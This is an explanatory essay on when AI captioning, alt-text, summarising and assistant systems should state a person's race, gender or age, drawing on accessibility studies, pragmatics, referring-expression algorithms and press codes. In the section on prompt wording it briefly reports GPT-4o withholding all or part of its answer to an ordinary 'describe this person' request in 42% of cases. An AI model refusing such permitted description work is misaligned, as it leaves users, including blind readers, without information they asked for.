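# When an AI Should Mention a Person's Race, Gender or Age in a Description

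## The choice a describing system makes

Many AI systems describe people when they caption photographs, write the text that a blind person's screen reader speaks in place of an image, summarise documents, or answer questions about what a camera shows. Every description either mentions or omits a person's race, gender or age. It can state these demographic attributes outright ("an elderly man") or imply them ("a grandfather").

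No agreed rule covers when a description should state a person's race, gender or age. Newspaper editors generally ask reporters to leave race out unless it bears on the story, while many accessibility advocates hold that a blind reader should get the same information as a sighted reader. The *Guide to Using Alt-text to Make Images More Accessible*, written for newsrooms by the science-journalism site The Open Notebook, calls the question "not fully settled" and leaves each newsroom to decide. Technology companies have to decide for far more pictures. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reports that users upload some 350 million images to Facebook each day.

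### Captions, alt text, summaries and answers

A caption accompanies an image that the reader can already see. Alt text is a short description included with an image on a web page for people who cannot see the image. AI researchers tend to call writing either one "image captioning", and *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this blurs two purposes. In its example, a photograph from Wikipedia's article on bananas, the caption explains that Cavendish bananas are the main variety on the world market, while the alt text reads "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas". From a sample of 10,000 articles, the paper estimates that about 91% of images on English Wikipedia have a caption and only 6% have alt text, some of which consists of nothing but the words "alt text". Among 96,918 images that had both, the captions contained more proper names, and people's looks came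 up mainly in the alt text, where "dark hair" and "white shirt" were among the most common word pairs.

A summarising system works from text instead of an image. If a police report calls someone "a 70-year-old Black man", the system doesn't have to guess his race, gender or age, but its summary can still keep or drop those words. An assistant's answer differs from the other three because someone has asked for it and can ask again. For example, a blind person might point a phone at a room and ask who is there. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a diary study of blind and low-vision people who use conversational models to get visual information.

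### How a model comes to write "a man"

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark et al., 2024) describes how one was built. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numerical vectors, a small connecting network converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the description one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "A photo of a", the word "woman" might get 50%, "person" 30% and "young" 10%. The model has no separate step for deciding whether to mention gender, and it writes "woman" when its training and instructions have made that word likely.

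Training begins with example captions. Deitke and colleagues asked people to talk about each image for at least 60 seconds, later 90, then used software to transcribe and tidy the speech. This produced about 1.3 million captions for 712,000 images. The speakers had seven questions to cover, about things such as objects and their counts, positions, background and colour, but none about people. Speakers said "someone", "a woman" or "an Asian woman" out of personal habit, and the model learned from their captions.

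Other projects did give guidance, but it conflicts. The instructions for *Crossmodal-3600* (2022), a set of captions in 36 languages for testing models, rank "young boy" above "young child" and "young child" above "person". *Winoground* (2022), another test set, uses "person" instead of "man" or "woman" because anything more specific would be a guess at identity.

Caption writers often guess a person's gender. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) describes a photograph of a snowboarder of no discernible gender in COCO, a widely used collection of photographs with captions. Two of the five writers described the snowboarder as male, two as female, and one wrote "snowboarder". Writers mention race much less often. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) estimated that COCO's writers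 used a racial term for 0.03% of people who appear white and 0.54% of people who appear Black, a rate eighteen times as high.

In newer training recipes, a model writes the captions. *Mage-VL* (2026) refined its captioning prompt in rounds, starting from 1,000 sample images. An agent running on GPT-5 scored the captions, and a human reviewer approved or rejected each change to the prompt. *Mage-VL* then ran the final prompt at large scale and added about 54 million examples of instructions about images. In a pipeline like this, including or omitting one line about people in the prompt can affect every caption the next model learns from.

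Many developers then train the model on human preferences, though Deitke and colleagues did not. A rater sees two answers to the same image and request and marks one as better. *VaPR* (2025) describes direct preference optimisation, a method that widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. If raters keep preferring "a person arranging flowers" to "a woman arranging flowers" when the figure has its back to the camera, the model shifts towards "person".

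*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) attributes the neutral wording of three of four small open models to this kind of training. When shown a figure whose gender was hidden and asked what it was doing, these three almost always answered in gender-neutral terms. The fourth, LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers male. All four had already been instruction-tuned, so comparing them cannot show which stage of training made the difference.

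The system receives its instructions last. The app's developer writes some, usually out of the user's sight, and the user types others. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) contains three sets of instructions for choosing among captions. The set for a picture book requires a sentence that a six-year-old can read aloud. The set for alt text requires the main subject and its most important visible action, without speculation. The third, modelled on a COCO annotator, specifies eight to fifteen plain words and no proper names. None of them mentions race, gender or age, so whether a caption includes these depends on the habits the system learned in training. Companies also have rules for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour, and the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, describes part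 of it as a five-level chain of command.

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the description. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) asked 15 models to "Describe this person in the image", then repeated the request with a clause saying that the person may have some disability. In their sample pair, the plain request produced a description of "a person" at a desk in a tidy office. Adding a clause about mental health disorders produced a description of someone "seemingly withdrawn and tense" from the same picture. Adding a disability clause led Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, to introduce unsupported interpretation in 94% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in under 3% of cases, but withheld all or part of its answer in 42%.

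### Inferring, stating, naming and treating differently

Arguments about describing people often fail to distinguish four things a system can do: infer an attribute, state it, identify the person by name, or treat people differently because of it. The subject here is stating an attribute, and a system can do any of the other three without stating it.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues' experiments show that a model can infer a person's gender without stating it, so neutral wording is poor evidence that it has inferred nothing. When people were clearly visible, a simple classifier could identify their gender from a model's internal activations with 97% accuracy. When gender was not visible, models that wrote "the person" still guessed if asked to answer male or female. All four models then labelled hairdressers male in 88 to 97% of images, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. For babysitters,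 the activations leaned female but the answer was male. People also infer without describing anyone. For *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), for instance, annotators recorded perceived gender presentation and age range, or "unknown", so that developers could check whether models perform equally well for everyone.

Identifying someone takes face recognition or outside knowledge, such as a name badge. COCO's caption writers were instructed not to give people proper names, but they still wrote "man" and "woman," according to *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024). A system that names someone must still choose what else to state. Hanley and colleagues cite the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York, whose sample alt text for a painting of Michelle Obama gives both her name and her skin tone.

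A model can treat people unequally without describing them. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) measured how strongly models answered "Yes" when linking personality traits to people in images. The models tended to attach negative traits to darker skin and positive ones to lighter skin. Removing the word "Black" from every caption would not change those scores.

### Needless mention and harmful omission

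Needless mention means stating an attribute that the description's purpose did not call for, and harmful omission means leaving out one that the reader needed. Both errors concern attributes that are correct. Calling a man a woman is instead an error of accuracy, whatever the description's purpose.

A needless mention does the most harm to the person described. A patient who appears in a leaflet as "a Black woman with diabetes", beside "a man with diabetes", becomes an example of a group she may not have wished to represent. It also harms her group if such mentions are more common for some groups than for others. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,200 descriptions from each of several models and found that "Black" and "Asian" were prominent in descriptions of Black and Asian people, while "white" was far rarer in descriptions of white people. The reader loses only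 a little time, though someone using a screen reader has to listen to every extra word.

A harmful omission affects the reader first. Hanley and colleagues describe an exhibition by the artist Lior Zalmanson that showed the alt text Facebook automatically generated for famous photographs. The text for a photograph of John F. Kennedy's car in Dallas, moments before the assassination, was "Ten people, car". The missing details are a name and an event, not a demographic attribute, but a reader who needed to know someone's race or age loses out in the same way. Omission can also harm the person described, if their race or gender was the point of the picture, and their group, if a milestone goes unrecorded. Facebook's own researchers also worried that automatic text might undermine the "creative ownership" of the person who posted the picture.

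A needless mention of race, gender or age is easier to notice than an omission. Any reader can object to a needless "Asian", but an omission leaves no trace in the text, and a blind reader cannot check the picture. During an outage on 3 July 2019, Facebook showed users alt text instead of images, and sighted people who had never come across alt text complained that it was vague. Without accidents like that, a company that relies on complaints will probably hear too little about omissions and gradually state less.

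### Five people in a waiting room

An invented photograph shows a clinic's waiting room. A dark-skinned woman of about fifty, in a grey suit, stands at the reception desk, with a puddle on the floor near her. An old man with light skin and a grey beard sits by the door, holding a walking stick. A man in his twenties, East Asian by appearance, sits under the window looking at his phone. Opposite him, a light-skinned woman of about thirty has a small child on her lap. The child's face is out of view.

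The photograph has five uses, and each seems to want its own description:

| Use | Task | A description that seems right |
|---|---|---|
| A stock-photo catalogue | Caption | Black businesswoman, senior man, young Asian man, and woman with small child in a clinic waiting room |
| A news story about waiting times | Caption | The waiting room at Hill Street clinic on Monday, when the average wait passed three hours |
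| A blind visitor looking for a colleague in his twenties | Assistant answer | There are two men here. The younger one is sitting under the window, looking at his phone |
| A page about the clinic's first Black director | Alt text | Dr Grace Cole, a Black woman in a grey suit, stands at the reception desk |
| An insurance file about a fall | Summary | The claimant slipped on water by the desk. A photograph shows the puddle and five people in the room |

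The catalogue entry is written to match how people search for pictures. When Huang and colleagues needed photographs of, for example, Hispanic women who were lawyers, they searched Google Images and kept only those whose descriptions stated race, gender and occupation. Stock agencies do supply such words, at least for gender. The *Winoground* team checked the titles and short descriptions of 371 photographs from Getty Images and found that only about 22 showed people but used no gendered word.

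The blind visitor's request is also realistic. Hanley and colleagues cite interviews in which blind people said that in public spaces they would like to find people they know and to hear about strangers' physical and demographic attributes. In this room, age and gender are enough to pick out the colleague, and "Asian" would also be enough. On the director's page, the word "Black" seems hard to leave out, but the fact that she is the director comes from the article, not the image. In the insurance file, mentioning race would add nothing about the puddle and might influence how someone handles the claim.

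*Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) ran a version of this exercise, placing each of 18 images in three different Wikipedia articles and asking people to describe it each time, with no guidance on what to include. One photograph of a church appeared under "Building material", "Roof" and "Christian cross". *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) applies the same idea to design, with the goal of putting first whatever fits the page's topic and purpose.

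Many of the captions that models learn from were written for pictures with no surrounding page. Kreiss and colleagues point out that the people who wrote captions for COCO and similar collections saw only the picture and had to decide for themselves what was worth including. A model that receives only the waiting-room photograph also has no way to tell which of the five descriptions to write.

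## What makes an attribute relevant

Only two of the five descriptions of the waiting room mentioned race. All five describe the same people, so the reader and the purpose must have determined whether race was worth stating. An attribute is relevant to the degree that stating it helps this reader with the description's purpose. A writer can estimate this by drafting the description without the attribute and asking what the reader would then fail to learn or be unable to do. For example, without "younger", the blind visitor looking for a colleague can't tell which of two men is the colleague.

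### Why stating an attribute implies that it matters

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in lectures at Harvard in 1967 that people expect each other's remarks to suit the purpose of the conversation. He divided this expectation into maxims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* sets out. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". Harmful omissions and needless mentions both break the maxim of quantity, because they give the reader too little or too much information for the purpose.

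Listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims, so they draw conclusions that nobody stated, which Grice called implicatures. In one of his examples, a driver says they are low on gas, and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. The driver concludes that the station is probably open, since otherwise the reply would not help.

"A Black lawyer parked badly" produces an implicature in the same way. Readers don't need the lawyer's race to understand what happened, so they look for another reason the writer included it. Many will conclude that the writer thinks race has something to do with the parking or finds a Black lawyer surprising, although the writer stated neither and can deny both.

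The effect also occurs with objects. Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, imagine a room with a single table. Someone who hears "Sit by the brown wooden table" may conclude that the colour or the wood matters. "Sit by the newly painted table" also contains more than the listener needs to find the table, but here the speaker wants her to infer that the paint may be wet and avoid touching it.

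In *Relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1995) built a theory of communication on the notion of relevance. They argue that human thinking aims for the largest effect with the least effort. Anyone who speaks takes up a listener's attention, and so implies that the information is worth it. *Relevance theory* (2004) defines an input as relevant to a person when it combines with what they already know to yield a true conclusion that matters to them, for instance by answering a question or settling a doubt.

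That last condition matters for race, gender and age because readers often have to supply the connection themselves. In an example from Wilson and Sperber's *Outline of Relevance Theory*, Peter asks whether George is a good sailor, and Mary answers that all the English are good sailors. Peter has to work out that George is English and that Mary is offering this as the reason. A reader of "a Black lawyer parked badly" also has to find a connection, and the only one available may be a false generalisation about Black drivers. In that case the word takes effort to process and leads the reader to a false belief, which isn't a benefit under the theory.

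Unneeded words don't always make listeners look for a hidden meaning. Dale and Reiter describe experiments in which people were shown a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, and had to identify the bird. They generally said "the white bird", although "the bird" would have been enough. If speakers do this all the time, listeners presumably don't look for a hidden meaning every time. Dale and Reiter suggest that Grice's maxims may only approximate a more general rule, that listeners look for a reason when a speaker says something unexpected. They had no experiments to test this.

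What a word implies probably depends on what readers are used to. English speakers say "a man" or "a woman" so routinely that "a woman missed her train" draws little attention to gender. "A Black woman missed her train" does draw attention to race, partly because writers rarely state that someone is white. In a stock-photo catalogue where every entry states race, "Black" in "Black businesswoman" probably implies nothing beyond her race.

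### Five ways an attribute can matter

An attribute can help a reader in at least five ways. It can distinguish one person from others, be the topic, explain an event, show who is represented, or answer the reader's question.

The blind visitor's colleague is a clear case of identifying someone. Suppose instead that an article refers to a boy in a class photograph of thirty uniformed pupils, and he is the only Black pupil. "Third row, ninth from the left" identifies him without mentioning race, but a sighted reader has to count along the row to find him, whereas they could find "the Black boy" at a glance. On Sperber and Wilson's account, the lower effort is a reason to state his race, though the boy might still prefer to be identified by his position.

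An attribute is relevant when it is what the page is about. Alt text for a photograph in a guide to eczema on dark skin has to state that the skin is dark, because readers want to learn how the rash looks on dark skin. Similarly, if a clinic publishes a page about Dr Cole as its first Black director, the alt text for her portrait has to mention her race. If the same portrait later appears on a page about her asthma research that mentions this milestone only in passing, a careful writer could either include her race in the alt text or leave it out.

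When an attribute caused an event, leaving it out removes the explanation. If a tribunal finds that a landlord turned away a couple because they were Black, a summary that mentions only "a couple" makes discrimination look like an ordinary refusal. The choice is harder when an attribute could explain an event but nobody knows whether it did. If an 84-year-old woman drives into a shopfront, many readers will blame her age once they know it. They may be right, but the brakes may have failed. Until someone has established the cause, stating her age suggests an explanation that the writer can't support.

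Race and age are relevant when a picture is meant to show who belongs somewhere. A university prints a poster of students of several races and ages to tell applicants that all of them are welcome, and alt text that reads "students on a lawn" leaves out that message. The purpose is less clear when a software company's home page has a stock photograph of a racially mixed team. The company may have chosen the picture for the mix of people, for the bright office, or because it was cheap. Alt text that omits race may therefore leave out part of what the company wanted to tell visitors, while alt text that lists each person's race may add a message the company didn't intend.

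An attribute is usually relevant when the user asks about it directly. If someone asks how many women are on a conference panel, "five panellists" doesn't answer the question. But if a landlord uploads a photograph of an applicant and asks whether she is Black, her race is highly relevant to his purpose, which is probably illegal. Relevance is therefore a reason to state an attribute, but other considerations can outweigh it, such as harm to the person described or lack of evidence. Grice's maxims already allow for lack of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker can be forced to choose between giving too little information and saying something without sufficient grounds.

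### Singling out one person, step by step

Dale and Reiter's incremental algorithm is an exact procedure for identifying something by description. They wrote it for objects such as dogs, cups and screws, but it also works for people.

The algorithm starts with a target, a set containing everyone else the listener might confuse with the target, and a list of attributes in a fixed order. It takes the first attribute and checks whether the target's value would rule out anyone in the set. If it would, the algorithm adds that value to the description and removes those people from the set. Otherwise it skips the attribute. It repeats this with the next attribute until the set is empty. It never removes a word from the description, even if a later word makes it unnecessary. It always includes a noun such as "dog" or "man".

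Suppose a system has to point out the man under the window to a sighted person looking at the same waiting-room photograph. It has recorded each person's type (man, woman or child), race, age and place in the room. The child has no recorded race, because the child's face is out of view. The system tries the attributes in the order type, race, age, place:

1. The target's type is "man". This rules out both women and the child, and leaves the old man.
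2. The target's race is "Asian". This rules out the old man, so nobody is left and the algorithm stops.

The result is "the Asian man", and the algorithm never considers age or place. If age comes before race, the second step adds "young" instead, which also rules out the old man, and the result is "the young man". If place comes straight after type, the result is "the man under the window". Repeating this for all five people gives:

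| Target | Race tried after type | Age tried after type | Place tried after type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of about fifty | the Black woman | the middle-aged woman | the woman at the desk |
| Old man | the white man | the old man | the man by the door |
| Man in his twenties | the Asian man | the young man | the man under the window |
| Woman of about thirty | the white woman | the young woman | the woman opposite the window |
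| Child | the child | the child | the child |

Every description in the table is accurate and identifies the right person. One order produces racial labels for four of the five people, while the other two produce none. Whoever sets the order therefore sets a policy on mentioning race, even if they think of it as a technical detail.

Dale and Reiter leave the order of attributes to the system's designer, who should base it on what people in that setting prefer. For a system that described electronic machinery, the list began with type, colour and label. They also suppose that speakers favour attributes that are easy to see. In descriptions of people, this would put race near the top, since *Racial Color Blindness* (Apfelbaum, Norton and Sommers, 2012) reports that people distinguish race in less than a seventh of a second. But COCO's caption writers hardly ever mentioned race, so a designer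 who copied them would put it near the bottom. Imitating people therefore doesn't settle where race should go.

A list with race at the top can produce needless mentions even when the algorithm works as intended. If the order is race, place, type, "Asian" rules out the other three adults but not the child, whose race the listener can't tell from the picture. "Under the window" then rules out the child. Place alone would have been enough, but the algorithm doesn't remove words it has already chosen, so the result is "the Asian man under the window".

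The descriptions depend on what the system records about each person as well as on the order of attributes. If it records race only for people who aren't white, the order with race after type still gives "the Black woman" and "the Asian man", but the other two adults become "the old man" and "the young woman".

A description can state gender through its noun. Dale and Reiter's algorithm uses an ordinary, middle-level noun by default, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "chihuahua", and a more specific one only if it would rule out more of the people who remain. If the designer chooses "man" and "woman" as the ordinary words, every description of an adult states gender, whether or not it helps, whereas with "person" gender appears only when it helps. Even with "person", the target among the five people in the waiting room would still be "the young man" when age comes after type, because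 "man" rules out three others. If only the two men were in the room, he would be "the young person".

Using as few attributes as possible doesn't always settle whether to mention race. In the waiting room, this rule would leave race out because race alone can't single anyone out when two people are white and the child's race is unknown. But if the child had stayed at home, "Asian" and "under the window" would each identify the young man, and both descriptions would use just one attribute. Dale and Reiter rejected the rule for other reasons. People don't speak that way, and the search becomes slow when there are many attributes. Finding a description that needs four out of 20 possible attributes can mean checking more than 6,000 combinations.

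Dale and Reiter also require that the listener know, or be able to perceive easily, that the description fits the target and nobody else. A blind visitor in the waiting room can't check anyone's skin colour or beard. He can use "the younger one" because he already knows that his colleague is in his twenties, and he can use "by the window" because he can walk there.

Dale and Reiter limited the algorithm to identification, and it gives poor results for the other four kinds of relevance. For example, on the page about the clinic's first Black director, the name "Dr Grace Cole" already identifies her, so the algorithm would not add "Black".

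### When people avoid naming race

An algorithm that ranks race high on its list of attributes mentions race whenever doing so narrows the choice. People often leave it out, even when mentioning it would clearly help them. *Color blindness and interracial interaction* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments with White participants. In one, participants were good at sorting faces by race but understated their ability. In the other, called the Political Correctness Game, each participant looked at an array of photographs, half of Black people and half of White people, and had to work out which one a partner was holding by asking as few questions as possible.

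Participants mentioned race less often with a Black partner than with a White one, and avoiding it made them communicate and perform worse. According to the 2012 review by Apfelbaum and colleagues, many avoided mentioning it even though they knew this would hurt their performance.

A later version of the game uses 30 photographs that vary by race, gender and background colour. A yes-or-no question about any of the three removes about half of those remaining, so asking about all three leaves about four. A player who asks only about gender and background colour has about eight left, and needs about one more good question to narrow the set as far.

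Children learn this avoidance at around ten. Apfelbaum, Pauker and colleagues (2008), in *Learning (not) to talk about race*, gave a similar task to children aged 8 to 11. Older children normally do better at sorting tasks, but here the 10- and 11-year-olds did worse than the 8- and 9-year-olds because they avoided mentioning race. They did not lack the skill, since they did better than the younger children when all the faces were White (Medical Xpress, 2008).

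Avoiding any mention of race to appear unprejudiced can also have the opposite effect. The 2012 review cites another study from 2008, in which Black observers judged White people who avoided mentioning race to be more biased than those who talked about it openly. But the study looked at conversations between people, so it doesn't show how readers judge a caption.

Most of this early work took place in Massachusetts, where nearly 80% of people were White. *The impact of social norms on navigating race in a racially diverse context* (Meyers, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports very different results from the 30-photograph game in Hawai'i. Of 91 Asian students, 84.6% mentioned race at least once, and on average they did so in 67.6% of rounds. When asked why, most said race narrowed down the choice or was easy to see. In a second study, 94.1% of Asian participants and 81.3% of White participants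 mentioned race at least once, a difference that could be due to chance.

In both Hawai'i studies, however, each participant played with an experimenter of their own group. Norton and colleagues had found the most avoidance when White participants faced a Black partner, so the lack of such pairings in Hawai'i may explain some of the difference between the two places.

A third study by Meyers and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause, because it randomly assigned 112 Asian students to three groups. One group watched a video of an earlier player who didn't ask about race and explained that people in Hawai'i don't use race "because it's racist". Another group saw the same player avoid race but say they weren't sure why. The control group saw no video.

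| Condition | Rounds in which participants mentioned race | Participants who never mentioned race |
|---|---|---|
| Video: mentioning race is racist | 14.2% | 67.6% |
| Video: no reason given | 35.8% | 48.7% |
| No video | 75.7% | 2.6% |

Race was equally useful in all three conditions, so the differences come from what participants had just learned about the social norm. Of those who heard that mentioning race was racist, only 27% gave a social reason for what they did. Most of the others talked about what was useful or visible, and some said they couldn't really tell someone's race by looking. Meyers and colleagues suggest that participants were justifying a choice they had made under social pressure.

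Someone who says that race was irrelevant to a description may have thought of that reason only after objecting to it. This is a problem for developers who train models on human preferences. A rater who marks down "the Asian man" may have judged that the reader didn't need to know the man's race, or may just have felt uncomfortable, and the recorded preference is the same either way. A model trained on enough ratings based on discomfort could learn to leave race out even when mentioning it is the quickest way to answer a question.

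The game is limited as evidence because its designers chose photographs that made race useful for solving a puzzle, and people don't usually describe pictures for that purpose. The coders also counted "dark skin" and "light complexion" as mentions of race, along with "African-American" and "White", so the results can't show whether people are more comfortable with appearance terms than with category terms.

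An attribute can be relevant because it helps explain an event. In another experiment in the 2012 review, schoolchildren heard a story about a teacher who either did or did not promote ignoring race, then read about playground conflicts, some of which involved racial discrimination. Those who had heard the teacher promote ignoring race were less likely to recognise clear discrimination, and certified teachers judged the incidents less serious based on these children's descriptions. An AI summary that leaves race out of a discrimination complaint could mislead readers in a similar way.

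### Deleting the word and substituting another group

The deletion test can help a writer judge whether a word is relevant. The writer removes the word and checks whether the reader loses anything the description's purpose requires. In "A Black lawyer parked badly," "Black" can be removed because the reader doesn't need it to understand the complaint. Reiter proposed a similar rule for computers in 1990, under which every part of a description must be necessary for identification. "The small black dog" breaks this rule if "the black dog" is enough to identify the dog.

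The test gives no clear answer when either of two details is enough to identify the person. In "the Asian man under the window", a writer can delete either "Asian" or "under the window" and the reader will still know which man is meant, but deleting both leaves two candidates. A writer who tests "under the window" first will remove it and then need to keep "Asian". The result depends on the order of testing, just as the incremental algorithm's result depends on the order of attributes.

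Deleting an attribute can also make a harmful omission look harmless. "Dr Grace Cole stands at the reception desk" reads like complete alt text, and only someone who knows the page's purpose would notice that "a Black woman" is missing. The deletion test is also awkward for gender, because a sentence needs a noun. The writer has to replace "woman" with "person", which some readers will find more noticeable.

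The substitution test is to put another group in the sentence and see whether it still sounds natural. "A white lawyer parked badly" sounds strange to most readers, which suggests that "Black" was never there to explain the parking. (Swap tests on AI models apply the same idea to the input instead of the finished sentence.)

Testing whether a word is needed by substituting another group can lead a writer to cut a useful word. "The clinic's first white director" would sound odd in most of Britain or the United States, but "Black" is still useful in "the clinic's first Black director". The appointment was worth reporting because the two groups have different histories.

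A useless word can also pass the substitution test. "A man missed the last train" and "a woman missed the last train" sound equally natural, although in most stories neither the reader nor the writer needs the passenger's gender. The word fails the deletion test, since "a passenger missed the last train" loses nothing. When the tests disagree, deletion is usually the better guide because it shows whether the reader needs the word. Substitution mostly measures what readers are used to.

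## Race and nationality in news reports

Reporters often have only minutes to decide whether race is relevant to a story, and little information beyond a police statement. Many news organisations therefore have written rules. The most influential are those of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. Most American newsrooms lack the resources to write their own style manual, so they rely on AP's (Poynter, 2019). AP charges for its stylebook, but universities copy parts of it into their own guides. Kutztown University's *KU Style Guide*, for example, reproduces the entry on race at length.

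### When a report may state race

According to AP's entry, race is often "an irrelevant factor", and drawing unnecessary attention to it can come across as bigotry. Reporters may mention it in stories about historic events, such as Barack Obama becoming the first Black US president, in detailed descriptions of wanted or missing people, and in stories about conflicts over race. In any other story, they should include it only if it is clearly relevant and the story explains why.

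Historic firsts take more judgement than AP's examples suggest, since almost any appointment is a first of some kind. The Diversity Style Guide's entry *race*, which draws on the rules of the National Association of Black Journalists, reserves mentions of race for events like winning a Nobel Prize or becoming mayor. Overplaying race could make an achievement seem to depend on race instead of ability. By this standard, a newspaper might report Dr Cole's appointment as clinic director without mentioning her race.

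A relevant label can still be wrong. The American broadcast journalists' association RTDNA, which updated its advice in February 2026, warns in *Guidelines for Racial Identification* that a police statement about someone's race may be a best guess in breaking news. Officers know more if they have spoken to a relative or seen official identification. RTDNA advises reporters who are unsure to ask the person, then the family, and to consider leaving race out if nobody can confirm it. It makes an exception for emergency alerts about endangered people, such as missing children. Newsrooms should pass these alerts on exactly as the police issue them, because a search can't wait for a relative to confirm someone's race.

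Clause 12 of the Editors' Code of Practice, which most British newspapers have agreed to follow, requires them to avoid details of a person's race, colour or religion unless these are "genuinely relevant to the story".

Germany's press council, the Presserat, has gone into more detail than any of these bodies. Under Guideline 12.1 of its Press Code, crime reports should normally leave out a suspect's membership of an ethnic, religious or other minority unless there is a justified public interest in it. The council's *Praxis-Leitsätze Richtlinie 12.1 des Pressekodex* lists circumstances that can create such an interest, such as when a judge keeps a foreign suspect in custody because he could easily flee abroad. Readers can't understand that decision without knowing the suspect's nationality, because a German in the same position would have been released.

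Other items on the list have less to do with explanation. An especially serious crime such as murder or terrorism can justify naming a suspect's origin, even though nationality does not in itself explain murder any better than it explains shoplifting. This criterion makes most sense if the public has a stronger claim to information about grave crimes. Yet the Presserat rules out pure curiosity as a reason, and a newsroom may find it hard to tell legitimate interest from widespread curiosity.

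Under the German guidance, a mention is also harder to justify if it appears in the headline, recurs through the article or serves only as a stylistic device. Editors remain responsible for mentioning a suspect's origin even when they copy it from a police release.

The Presserat still enforces the rule. In June 2026 it reprimanded a local newspaper for giving suspects' nationalities in six reports of minor offences, according to its *Rügen für Falschberichterstattung und Schleichwerbung* (2026). The offences included a theft, graffiti and an argument in which a man allegedly tried to hit a council worker with a shopping bag. The complaints committee found no link between any of the offences and the suspect's nationality.

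### Gender and age

Journalists state gender and age much more freely. AP's advice on them, as Kutztown University presents it, is mostly about which word to use. "Boy" and "girl" are acceptable for people under 18 but always inaccurate for adults. Calling a Black male of any age a "boy" can recall the way some white people once addressed Black men, so AP prefers an exact age, or a word such as "teen" or "child".

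The College of Policing, which sets standards for police forces in England and Wales, makes a similar distinction in its guidance *Arrests, charges and judicial outcomes*. Press officers can release an arrested person's gender and age in any ordinary case, but they may consider releasing ethnicity or nationality only in high-profile or sensitive cases. Germany's Press Code forbids discrimination on grounds of sex, but its guideline on leaving out a suspect's group applies only to minorities.

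*The Usual Suspects* (Keita, Renault and Valette, 2022) quotes two accounts of the rape of two girls in the German town of Weil am Rhein. The *Stuttgarter Zeitung* described the suspects as "three youths and a man", while the broadcaster SWR called them "four Syrians between 14 and 21 years of age". Both accounts gave some idea of the suspects' ages. A journalist at the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* later asked why the paper had withheld their nationality.

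The difference probably exists because reporters give gender and age for nearly everyone, so mentioning them singles nobody out. The problem returns when reporters mention either one selectively, such as when a newspaper gives a driver's age in a crash report only if the driver is old.

### Why a suspect's description must be detailed

AP allows race in the description of a wanted person only if the description is detailed and not solely racial. Its example is a white man about six feet tall and 200 pounds, with black hair and blue eyes, in a plaid shirt and a Seattle Mariners baseball cap. The National Association of Black Journalists likewise accepts skin colour in a highly detailed description but rejects vague ones such as "tall, dark clothes".

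A hypothetical example shows why detail matters. Suppose the police in a town with 2,000 Black men are looking for one of them. "A tall Black man in dark clothes" might fit 200 of them on a winter evening. Anyone who reports a man from that description has at best a 1 in 200 chance of being right, and 199 innocent men come under suspicion. If the police add a scar through the left eyebrow, a limp and a green rucksack, perhaps two men fit. The public is then much more likely to find the right man, and mentioning his race exposes far fewer people to a false accusation.

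In a vague description such as "a tall Black man in dark clothes", race narrows the search more than any other detail, because tall men in dark clothes are common in every group. Readers who can't recognise an individual from the description can still remember that the suspect was Black.

In the detailed version, by contrast, race might fail the deletion test, because a reader could probably spot AP's man by his height, hair, eyes and cap without being told that he is white. One practical reason to keep the word "white" is that he can take off the cap and change his shirt. Another is that people notice race from further away than eye colour.

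AP tells reporters to remove the racial reference once the police arrest the suspect or someone finds the missing person. By then, nobody needs it to recognise the person. If the report of an arrest still calls the suspect "Black", it implies that his race helps explain the crime.

### The argument for leaving race out

The argument for these rules is that mentioning a person's race implies that it matters to the story, and that if crime reports keep mentioning race for one group, readers come to associate that group with crime. Reporters should therefore mention race only when they have a good enough reason.

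The first step also applies to flattering stories. In the Times Republican's *They are Americans* (2019), a columnist recalls identifying experts by race when she was trying to bring more minority voices into news stories. A colleague's questions persuaded her that the labels had made the experts' race seem more noteworthy than their expertise.

Some evidence for the second step comes from studies that Keita and colleagues review. Couttenier and colleagues (2021) compared crime records with coverage in 12 Swiss newspapers before the 2009 referendum on banning minarets. Where papers over-reported violent crimes by foreigners relative to those by Swiss people, more people voted for the ban. They estimated that without this bias, national support would have been 4.1 percentage points lower. But they measured bias in which crimes the papers covered, not in whether a report named the suspect's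 origin.

In April 2013 AP stopped using the term "illegal immigrant", which had more effect on newspapers that took more of their copy from AP. Djourelova (2022) found that people more exposed to those papers became less likely to support restrictive immigration policies. A style rule at one agency can therefore shift opinion, although "illegal immigrant" expresses a judgement that "Syrian" or "Black" doesn't.

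Readers also respond differently to a suspect's nationality. In an experiment described by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, participants with xenophobic attitudes found crime reports especially credible when the suspects were foreign nationals. Participants with hardly any such attitudes tended to find those reports less credible than ones in which the suspects were German or their origin wasn't given. The experiment measured only how credible people found a report, so it can't show whether reading many such reports changes their views of foreigners. The results do suggest that an editor can't satisfy both groups with one policy.

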